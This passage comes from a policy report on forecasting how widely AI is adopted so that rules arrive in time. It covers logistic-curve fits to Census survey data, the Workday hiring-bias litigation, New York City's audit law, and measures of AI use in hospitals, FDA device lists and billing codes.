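
| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate k | Inflection point | October 2027 | October 2029 | July 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | Mid-March 2026 | 31.5% | 38% | 40% |
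| 60% | 0.61 | Early May 2027 | 33.7% | 49% | 59% |
| 100% | 0.50 | Late December 2028 | 35.1% | 60% | 91% |

The inflection dates span 33 months, and the earliest has already passed, but the forecasts for October 2027 differ by less than four percentage points. A straight line through the two readings gives 33 percent for that month, so a one-year forecast hardly needs a logistic curve.

The AI Act's lead time for stand-alone high-risk systems is six years and seven months. A new rule that takes as long, counting from December 2026, would start in July 2033. That far ahead, an adoption forecast is little more than the ceiling the forecaster assumed, so fitting a curve to current adoption data gives the rule's authors almost no idea of how widespread AI will be when the rule starts.

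The 22 readings in between do not help much in choosing a ceiling. For the two weeks ending 3 May 2026, the three curves differ by only 0.2 points (21.1, 21.0 and 20.9 percent), while successive readings have differed by as much as 1.4. The actual reading was 19.5 percent, below all three, because growth sped up over the period. Average adoption rose from 17.9 percent over the first eight surveys to 19.9 over the next eight and 22.9 over the last eight, increases of 11 and then 15 percent. On a logistic curve, proportional growth can only fall. Sampling error may explain part of the speed-up, but a fitting program with no limit on the ceiling would keep raising it past 100 percent.

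A forecaster can also test the method on past data. Fitting the same curves to the readings for 16 November 2025 and 19 April 2026 gives a forecast of 22.5 to 22.8 percent for early October 2026, depending on the ceiling. The actual figure was 24.6 percent. The choice of ceiling changed the forecast by 0.3 points, while the change in the growth rate caused an error of about 2 points over a period when adoption rose by less than 5 points. The range of 31.5 to 35.1 percent for October 2027 is therefore too narrow. Starting the fit from the low reading of early February 2026 instead of the November one gives 33 to 39 percent.

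These errors are tolerable for many purposes. A regulator could reasonably plan on about a third of US businesses using AI in October 2027, give or take several percentage points, but not around an inflection date.

### Finding the ceiling some other way

Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge from outside the series. An epidemic, for example, cannot infect more people than there are in the population. Adoption likewise cannot exceed 100 percent of firms, but its actual ceiling could be lower. David Tátrai and Zoltán Várallyay, who fitted logistic curves to early COVID-19 cases, suggested that forecasts become reliable once the count passes a third of the ceiling, but the ceilings they estimated turned out to be far too low. By their rule, forecasts from the Census series are already reliable if the ceiling is 60 percent, but not yet if it is 100 percent.

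Griliches explained the ceilings for hybrid corn by how profitable the seed was in each place, and something similar may be possible for AI. The U.S. Census Bureau now asks firms that do not use AI why not, and subtracting the share of all firms that say it has no use in their business gives a rough ceiling. That ceiling applies only to the products on sale today and could rise as they improve. Southern farmers in 1940 could truthfully have said that hybrid corn did not suit their land, but seed companies later bred varieties that did.

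Comparing groups of firms can make some ceilings less plausible. In early May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, with no significant change since December, which might suggest that adoption levels off at about 40 percent. But adoption among firms with at least 250 employees had passed that level by October and was still rising. A national ceiling of 40 percent remains possible because most firms are small, but most small firms would have to stop well short of the level large firms have already reached.

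Knowing the growth rate gives only limited help in estimating the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last of them at 27 percent of the ceiling, and estimated the ceiling 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, but the standard deviation was higher when it was known, at 0.19 compared with 0.14. The test also favored the method, because the method began by treating every ceiling from 0 to 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range is 1, the true ceiling.

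A forecaster can also borrow the growth rate of an earlier technology. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, lists several such rates. The table converts three of them into logistic growth rates, assuming a ceiling of 100 percent, and applies each to AI use by US firms from October 2026.

| Earlier technology | Spread | Growth rate k | AI would reach 50% of firms in |
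|---|---|---|---|
| Computers at work | 24.6% to 49.8% of employed adults, 1984–1997 | 0.09 | 2039 |
| Electricity in factories | 9% to 53% of horsepower, 1909–1929 | 0.12 | 2035 |
| Social media | 5% to over 40% of adults, 2005–2010 | 0.51 | 2028 |

Computer use at work took 13 years to double from 24.6 percent, the same figure as AI use by firms in October 2026. The Census readings so far look much more like social media, with a growth rate of 0.50 on the same assumption. This gives some reason to prefer the faster comparison, but that reason comes from the Census readings themselves, so the borrowed figure adds little. Signing up for a chatbot is like joining a social network, but rebuilding a hiring department or a hospital's records around AI may be more like rewiring a factory.

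Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, show how much a borrowed curve can determine a result. They estimate which US occupations are at risk from AI agents, systems that complete whole workflows without a person stepping in. Their logistic adoption curve has a ceiling of 92 percent and an inflection in spring 2024 for San Francisco, and a ceiling of 78 percent and an inflection in autumn 2025 for New York. They chose these numbers from regional data on patents and investment and from business surveys, and they describe the adoption parameters as calibrated. They take their bounds for the growth rate, 0.25 and 2.1, from outside sources. At 0.25, adoption takes more than 17 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of its ceiling, and at 2.1 it takes about two.

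The New York curve was at 39 percent in autumn 2025, when 17.3 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used any AI. The two figures measure different things in different places, so they don't strictly conflict. But the finding that 93 percent of the occupations studied will pass a risk threshold in San Francisco by 2030 depends heavily on a curve that nobody has fitted to adoption measurements taken over time.

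### Asking firms and experts

Firms have information about their own plans that adoption curves do not include. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months began to rise in August 2024, but growth in actual use did not speed up until the start of 2025. This is the best example so far of an indicator that showed a change in the growth rate before it happened, which the fitted curves above failed to do.

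Firms' forecasts were also reasonable in size. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and Allen found that adoption was in line with that by the end of June. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis reports in *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* that expectations were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

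A two-point error is large when the expected rise is only about four points. The direction of the error has also changed. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, the paper behind that summary, found that adoption fell short of firms' plans in 2023, then briefly exceeded them, and nearly matched them in late 2025. They describe this as a learning curve, but later Census readings suggest that the learning is incomplete. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms expected around the turn of 2026 that adoption would reach 22 percent within six months, and the readings from mid-May to late July averaged about 21 percent. Between December and May the expected figure never rose above about 23 percent, yet actual use was 25.0 percent by 1 November. The fitted curves had been too low by a similar amount over much the same period.

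Sector figures are less precise. Goldschlag puts their standard errors at 1 to 3 points, and in November 2025 finance firms expected a rise of only about 3 points. TechInformed reports that firms in finance and professional services underestimated how much their AI use would grow into the spring of 2026. Both were already among the sectors with the highest use, and a regulator watching them would have had the least warning.

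Even an accurate answer covers only six months. That is too short to write a new rule, but may be long enough to issue guidance or to begin the technical work on a rule that a legislature has already authorised.

Expert panels can look further ahead, but evidence on their accuracy is thin. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, reviews forecasts of when AI will match people at most work. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the experts' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires firms to adopt the machines, moved 48 years closer, to 2116. Rewording a question about the same milestone could shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Few of these forecasts have reached their dates, so we can't yet tell how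 well calibrated the experts are.

Those questions are much harder than how many hospitals will use a given tool in two years. A panel on adoption in one sector could include vendors who know their order books and managers who know their budgets, and its forecasts could soon be checked against what happened. Sarma and colleagues also recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different policy. A regulator could usefully ask for the expected adoption rate with and without an audit requirement that takes effect in 2028.

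Combining several forecasts usually helps, particularly when the methods make different errors, according to *Forecasting*, a large review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020). But for AI in 2026, the curves and the firms' own plans were both too low, so averaging them would have given another low forecast.

### Forecasting when adoption will reach a chosen level

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by estimating when adoption will pass a stated level instead of estimating the inflection date, which depends on an unknown ceiling. The level stays the same whatever the ceiling turns out to be. A regulator loses little by dropping the inflection date, because it is not the lock-in point.

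On the three Census curves, adoption passes 30 percent in late April 2027 if the ceiling is 100 percent, in early May if it is 60, and in early July if it is 40, a spread of less than three months. Adoption passes 50 percent in late December 2028 if the ceiling is 100 percent and in late December 2029 if it is 60, but never reaches that level if the ceiling is 40. The method therefore works only for levels slightly above the present one.

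Fitting an adoption curve would be much more useful with a measure closer to lock-in, such as the share of job applications that AI rejects without human review, but no such data series exists yet.

### When the ceiling moves

The equations treat the ceiling L as fixed, but a better product can raise it. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, build a logistic model in which each technology's ceiling rises as related technologies develop, so its growth can level off and then start again. They designed the model to reproduce this pattern, which they see in the history of computing, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not independent evidence for it.

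A higher ceiling can greatly change a forecast. On the Census curve with a 40 percent ceiling, growth peaked in March 2026, and by October 2027 adoption is 31.5 percent and rising by less than 6 points a year. If a new kind of AI system then doubles the ceiling to 80 percent and k stays the same, adoption immediately starts rising by 16 points a year. It reaches a new inflection point in April 2028, two years after the one that seemed to mark the start of the slowdown.

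No reading taken before October 2027 would show this coming. A regulator is more likely to learn of it from the technology itself, for instance if a tool that could only summarise CVs begins to conduct interviews. Such a change is a reason to discard the old curve and start a new one, even if the survey figures have not moved, and to treat a flat series with caution. For uncertain fits, Modis advises trying several weightings of the data and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent readings the most weight. That protects somewhat against the low bias, but it cannot account for an unreleased product.

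### Stating a forecast so that others can score it

A forecast needs to specify a data series, date, level and probability so that others can check it. "AI adoption will keep growing quickly" is so vague that it can hardly turn out to be wrong. A checkable forecast would be an 80 percent chance that the Census Bureau's all-business AI adoption rate, averaged over the full cycle of six surveys ending nearest 1 October 2027, will be between 30 and 40 percent.

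One standard way to score such a range is to take its width and add a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80 percent range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range. Lower scores are better. The table compares the range above with a range of 32 to 35 percent, roughly the spread of the three fitted curves.

| Outcome | Score for 30–40% | Score for 32–35% |
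|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10 | 3 |
| 36% | 10 | 13 |
| 42% | 30 | 73 |

The narrow range scores better if the curves are right and much worse if growth speeds up again, as it did in 2026. A forecaster who expects to be scored this way has a reason to give a range that reflects their actual uncertainty.

The usual measure of a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives a 75 percent chance that adoption will pass 30 percent by 1 July 2027 scores 0.06 if it does and 0.56 if it does not. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that adds nothing. There is also little point in using a fitted curve that scores no better than a simple rule, such as assuming that the coming year's rise will equal the last one.

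One result is very weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 independent predictions at 80 percent, anywhere from 13 to 19 could easily come true. A forecaster whose predictions come true only 70 percent of the time would average 14, which is within that range. Forecasts for 20 sectors at once provide less evidence than 20 independent predictions, because one new model can raise adoption in every sector in the same month.

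The forecast should also state what happens if the survey changes. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that in September 2025 about 14 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The survey's wording changed that November, so nobody can find out whether those firms were right.

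## Hiring

Employers use AI to write job adverts, schedule interviews, score CVs, conduct interviews and reject applicants. Writing adverts and scheduling interviews have little effect on lock-in, but most surveys count them together with scoring and rejecting applicants.

### What the surveys count

SHRM, the main US association of human resources (HR) staff, reports that 27 percent of organisations use AI in recruiting, more than in any other HR function. It lists writing job adverts, matching CVs to jobs and scheduling interviews as the most common uses.

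Other surveys cover AI's role in hiring decisions, and their results differ widely. MyPerfectResume, a company that helps people write CVs, surveyed 1,000 American HR employees through an online panel in March 2026 for *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, and 73 percent said their employers used AI in hiring decisions. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) adds that 65 percent said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them. In a survey of hiring managers by Resume Genius, a similar company, only 6 percent said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*.

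Two more surveys report CV screening separately from general AI use. Hirevue, which sells AI interviewing and assessment software, published the *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026). HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* reports a survey by Resume.org. Resume.org gave its figures for particular tasks as shares of the companies using AI, and the table converts them into shares of all companies surveyed.

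| Source | Who answered | General use | Use in judging applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM | Organisations with HR staff, 2026 | 27% in recruiting | Not separated |
| MyPerfectResume | 1,000 US HR employees, March 2026 | Not separated | 73% in hiring decisions; 65% reject before human review |
| CPA Practice Advisor | About 1,000 hiring managers, 2026 | About 80% | 19% screen out by rules that people set; 6% with limited human review |
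| Hirevue | Over 3,100 hiring managers worldwide, 2026 | 77% of HR teams regularly | 43% screen CVs |
| HR Tech Feed | 1,399 US workers who know their firm's hiring, August 2025 | 57% | 45% review CVs; 19% use AI in interviews |

The 65 and 6 percent figures probably measure different things. Employers have long used simple rules to reject applicants without a required licence, for example, and many HR employees would call that automatic rejection. But at most 25 percent of managers in the Resume Genius survey reported any kind of AI rejection, so wording alone may not explain the gap. Neither figure is a safe estimate of how often AI rejects applicants without human review.

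All five surveys mostly miss small firms, which often have no HR staff. SHRM's figure for recruiting alone is higher than the Census Bureau's latest rate for any use of AI, about 25 percent. The companies behind the other four surveys could also profit from high figures. Job seekers who believe that a machine reads CVs first have more reason to pay for help with theirs.

Better evidence of what employers have switched on comes from a lawsuit against Workday, whose HR software more than 11,500 organisations use. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes a filing in which the company compared 112 employers that had enabled at least one of the three disputed AI features with nearly 500 that had enabled none. All of them had rejected or ignored the people suing. About 18 percent had therefore enabled at least one feature. These employers are not a random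 sample, and some may use another company's AI, but the count is based on software settings rather than on survey respondents' understanding of what AI means.

Employers don't always have to buy an AI hiring feature separately. Workday's *Set Up Candidate Skills Match* (2026), a guide for administrators, says the tool, which compares CVs with job postings, is automatically available to customers on one of the company's two standard contracts. A regulator watching procurement records would see no new purchase when those customers started using it.

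### Few vendors and many applications

Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are Workday customers, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. That shows concentration in the software that stores applications, but not necessarily in AI screening. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) counted 22 vendors behind 44 bias audit reports that employers and vendors had published under a New York City law. No good figure exists for the share of applications that each vendor's AI scores.

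Applicants use AI too. Hirevue puts the share of candidates who use it for their CVs at 71 percent, but it surveyed hiring managers, who see only the finished CV. If AI makes applying almost effortless, employers will receive more applications, and those applications will look more alike, so employers will have more reason to buy screening tools. Applicants who expect a machine to reject them then have more reason to apply everywhere, much as in Collingridge's hedging circle.

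An employer that has let its recruiters go may find it impossible to handle the volume of applications without AI, especially for popular jobs. The plaintiffs in the Workday case, citing a company witness, say that Workday Recruiting handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024. At ten minutes each, reading all the applications would take about 59 million hours, the work of some 36,000 full-time recruiters. There were about 13 applications for each offer, which would take a little over two hours to read, and the average employer could manage that. But a job that attracts 2,000 applicants would need more than 300 hours of reading. The difficulty has probably grown since 2024.

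A shared vendor can also repeat one mistake across many employers. Derek Mobley, who brought the Workday case, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and that every one rejected him, sometimes within hours. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) explains that the court accepted, at an early stage, that he had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday replies that two companies built the three features at issue, on different data, and that each customer configures them. If Workday is right, correcting the model would not correct each employer's settings, and a regulator would have to deal with employers one by one.

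People harmed by AI hiring tools often can't tell that they were. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case against Workday, which argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. The court has not ruled on these claims. An expert might still be able to estimate ages from graduation dates, if the CVs survive.

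### New York City's audit law

New York City made the first serious attempt to require oversight of automated hiring tools. In early 2020, a council member introduced the bill that became Local Law 144, and the council passed it in late 2021. After two postponements, enforcement began on 5 July 2023, about three and a half years after the bill was introduced, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

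The law is narrow. An employer using a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often candidates of each sex and ethnic group get a favourable result. If a tool passes 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.7. US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city sets no minimum. It also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, two of the grounds in the Workday case.

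Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied the law in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per company searching the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the result does not show that the other employers broke it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright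 and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit could mean that an employer uses no AI, has decided its tool falls outside the law, or is hiding a bad result.

That discretion also kept the law from producing usable adoption data. The student study found audits for about 5 percent of its employers, and Gerchick and colleagues later found them for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. These rates are far below any survey's estimate of AI use in hiring, and nobody can calculate the true rate from them. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used each tool, information that no survey has supplied. The city could have used those dates to plot an adoption curve, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date in 86 percent of the 116 audits they collected up to November 2024.

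The published audits are probably not typical. In the student study, only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Clients can have good reason to withhold an audit, since a published low ratio might help someone sue. In the larger collection, 53 percent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the student study's figure because one audit contains many ratios.

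Missing data weaken even the published results. Most audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unidentified applicants belonged to whichever group was being checked, and 28 percent if they resembled the identified applicants. Some employers also erased each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, and several posted what appeared to be the same results for Hirevue's tools.

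In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Researchers had already listed all 32 as having published audits, so the department's review could not show how many other companies had wrongly decided that the law did not cover them.

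The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full. It refused to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to study why so few people complain. According to the Comptroller's release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know a tool exists, so they can hardly complain about it. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that conducts the bias audits the law requires, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's.

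New York City required audits before most employers had AI screening in place, but it learned very little because it let employers decide whether they were covered. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the output, and Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file their audits in one public place. Both changes would still be easy to make. Reaching the vendors that hold the models and training data would be harder because, as Wright and colleagues note, the city has power over employers in its area but not over software companies based elsewhere.

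### Colorado and other states

Colorado passed a much broader law but never enforced it. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, would have imposed duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems, including hiring tools, from February 2026. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes industry criticism, a federal lawsuit and the attorney general's decision not to enforce the act that summer. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, and the original "will not take effect" (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

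Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Goodwin lists the EU's delay of its own rules among the pressures behind the change. The new law concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Employers must keep records for three years, according to Particle's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the duties start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays them.

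Record-keeping requirements survived the political bargaining, as the ranking of requirements by cost would predict. Human review also survived, although it ranks as harder to add. However, the duty applies to individual decisions and does not require a person to read every application.

Illinois and California instead built on existing discrimination law. Since 1 January 2026, the amended Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions and has barred uses with a discriminatory effect. California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the related data for four years. California's rule may be more useful to future auditors, because it preserves evidence of harms that nobody has yet thought to look for. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from citing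 their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

### Oversight through the courts

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. His main remaining theory is disparate impact, under which a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful even without intent. Workday argued that it could not be liable because it was not the applicants' employer. The court let the claims proceed because Workday could count as an agent of the employers that use its software, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. If that holds, a court could act against the vendor, which New York City could not.

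In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let people over 40 join the age claim. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people and would be hard to identify. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, she answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss the claims in June 2026. In November Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse a wider class action that would also cover race, sex and disability. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

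Litigation is slow, but it can address decisions made before anyone wrote a rule, and it has already produced a count of the employers that enabled Workday's features. It also depends less on who is in government. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the federal employment regulator deleted its guidance on AI and discrimination, and that President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law. Mobley's private suit against Workday continued despite these changes.

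Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports no evidence of disparate impact in the grades, from A to D, that its Spotlight tool gave applicants for Workday's own jobs around New York between September 2025 and February 2026. The analysis covered only the five job types with the most applications and left out anyone who had not stated their sex or race. In August 2026 Workday gave customers the option of a new method for calculating the grades. An audit of the old method provides little information about the new one, so an annual audit can be out of date within months.

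### How near the lock-in points are

Registration is unlikely to become hard to add any time soon. Workday could identify which of some 600 employers had enabled a feature, so a vendor can evidently produce such a list at modest cost, and New York's law failed because of its scope rather than the cost of filing. This judgement is fairly secure for screening software but weaker for recruiters who paste CVs into a general chatbot, because no hiring vendor has a record of that.

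Auditing how a tool behaves today is also still easy, since six months of Workday's own data were enough for one audit. The lock-in point has already passed for past decisions wherever employers or vendors discarded the scores or never collected applicants' ages. The evidence for this is moderate, because it comes largely from one lawsuit and from audits that employers chose to publish. A state that wants to audit hiring in 2030 should require employers and vendors to collect and keep these records now, even if it has not decided what the audit will test.

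Human review is the hardest to judge. Most employers could still have recruiters read a random sample of applications. A rule requiring a person to read every application is probably near its lock-in point at large employers with very popular jobs. It is probably not near that point for most employers, since about four-fifths of the employers in the Workday filing had not enabled the disputed features. Confidence is low because no survey counts the recruiters who can still screen without AI. At the pace of Local Law 144, a rule proposed in December 2026 would take effect in mid-2030, which could easily be too late for the largest employers.

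A regulator could get better warning from data that employers already hold. Application software generally records when each application arrived, when a recruiter first opened it and when the rejection went out. The share of rejections sent before anyone opened the application would show how far recruiters have stopped reading applications unaided. That share would include rejections of people who failed a simple licence check, so employers would have to report those separately.

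## Medicine

Medicine has better records of AI adoption than hiring does. American hospitals answer a yearly survey about their software, the FDA lists the AI devices it has authorised, and doctors bill insurers for some AI services under separate codes. But each source covers only some of the tools in use, and the tools have spread at very different speeds.

### Adoption by kind of tool

The hospital survey separates predictive AI, which estimates a risk such as a patient's chance of readmission, from generative AI, which writes text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses the answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. It reports that 81 percent used one or both, and that hospitals with any AI used it for an average of nine of the 16 tasks listed.

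The table compares their figures with earlier ones from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, and from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). The last row comes from an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*.

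| Kind of tool | Latest rate | Earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive models, anywhere in the hospital | 69% of hospitals, 2025 | – |
| Predictive models inside the record system | 57% of hospitals, 2025 | 71%, 2024 |
| Help with reading medical images | 55% of hospitals, 2025 | – |
| Note-taking during visits | 73% of hospitals, 2025 | – |
| Generative AI inside the record system | 61% of hospitals, 2025 | 31.5%, 2024 |
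| Summaries of medical research | 39% of doctors, 2026 | 13%, previous survey |

Hospitals have used predictive models for decades, and the share using them rose slowly, from 66 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024. The 2025 figure was 57 percent, but the drop probably comes from that year's questionnaire, which had separate questions about tools inside and outside the record system. Use of generative AI inside the record system nearly doubled in a year. Most of that growth came from note-taking software, which records a visit and drafts the doctor's note.

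Hospitals' own plans predicted the growth fairly well. In 2024, 31.5 percent used generative AI in their record systems and another 24.7 percent planned to within a year. Together that makes 56 percent, and the actual figure in 2025 was 61 percent. This supports the idea that planned use gives better warning for systems that an organisation must budget for and install. But the forecast came too late to be useful. Everson and colleagues published it on 12 December 2025, two months after the 2025 survey had closed, and its results did not appear until October 2026.

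A hospital's choice of record system also affects how soon it adopts AI. In 2024, 49 percent of hospitals using Epic, the leading vendor, had generative AI in their records, compared with 16 percent of those using Oracle. After allowing for size, ownership and other differences, Richwine and colleagues found Epic hospitals about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI in 2025. A regulator could therefore get earlier warning from Epic's release schedule than from a survey. The schedule would be less useful for imaging, where 73 percent of the hospitals using AI rely only on other suppliers.

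Surveys of doctors are harder to interpret. The AMA reports that 81 percent used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38 percent in 2023. Becker's *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years* says the same 81 percent reported "awareness or use", which would be a much weaker claim. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 72 percent, from a sample of 2,051 doctors instead of 1,692. The research-summary figure is more useful because it is about a specific activity, but it doesn't show whether doctors used a medical product or a general chatbot. A hospital has no purchase record for a chatbot on a doctor's phone, so the hospital survey wouldn't count it either.

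The Census Bureau's two-week survey is faster, but its noise makes the sector hard to forecast. Among businesses in health care and social assistance, AI use rose from 18.1 percent in November 2025 to 27.6 percent in early October 2026. The next reading, the first with the new name for AI, was 24.6 percent. A straight line from November 2025 reaches about 38 percent by October 2027 if drawn through the early October figure, and about 32 percent if drawn through the next reading. The longer trend is clearer. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the use of AI to produce goods or services more than tripled in health care between 2023 and 2025.

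The sector rate also combines doctors' offices, nursing homes, hospitals and child-care centres. Doctors' offices write a note for every visit, so they have an obvious use for note-taking software, while nursing homes spend more time on daily care. A rate of 27 percent could mean that most doctors' offices use AI and hardly any nursing homes do, or that use is spread evenly. Hospitals barely affect the figure because there are only about 6,000 of them and the survey counts every firm equally.

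### Device lists and billing codes

According to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, the FDA's list contained 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. The agency authorised 65 of them in 2018, 225 in 2023 and 335 in 2025. These figures measure supply rather than adoption, because each device counts once regardless of how many hospitals, if any, use it.

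The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices is also incomplete and sometimes late. The agency warns on the list's web page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive because it relies on the wording of authorisation documents. Lenz (2025) notes in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* that the FDA did not update it between September 2024 and July 2025. The delay was avoidable, since anyone could find the new devices in the agency's searchable databases.

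Billing codes measure how often AI tools are used, because a doctor files one each time a patient receives a service. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) made the first large count in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searching 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for codes created for AI. The FDA had authorised over 500 AI devices, but only two kinds of tool, one for coronary artery disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims.

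In later data, billed use of AI grew fast from a tiny base. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, counted 335 billed AI services in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023. Over the whole period, 8,272 of 16 million patients, or about one in 1,900, received one. Three-quarters of the claims were for one tool that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. By Mesko's yearly counts, the FDA had authorised about 865 AI devices by the end of 2023, but Zhang and colleagues had billing codes for only 11 AI services.

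Billing codes greatly understate use. Most AI earns no separate fee, so claims for it remain rare even though 55 percent of hospitals use it to read images. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* lists only two AI tools with permanent codes in late 2024. Others have temporary codes. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* explains that these let doctors record use but do not guarantee payment. Doctors therefore have less reason to file them. The heart-scan tool, the most common AI service, has since moved from temporary codes to a permanent one, so a researcher who counted only the old codes would miss its later use.

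The CPT billing codes could still become a good indicator of lock-in. In 2022 the AMA, which maintains them, began classifying AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, depending on how much of the work the software does. A rising share of claims for autonomous services would show that doctors are handing decisions over to software, which no adoption survey measures.

### The 1976 device law

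Until 1976 the FDA had no general power to review medical devices before sale. The Medical Device Amendments of that year gave it this power but let products already on the market stay there. Makers of high-risk older devices did not have to prove safety and effectiveness until the FDA required evidence for that type of device.

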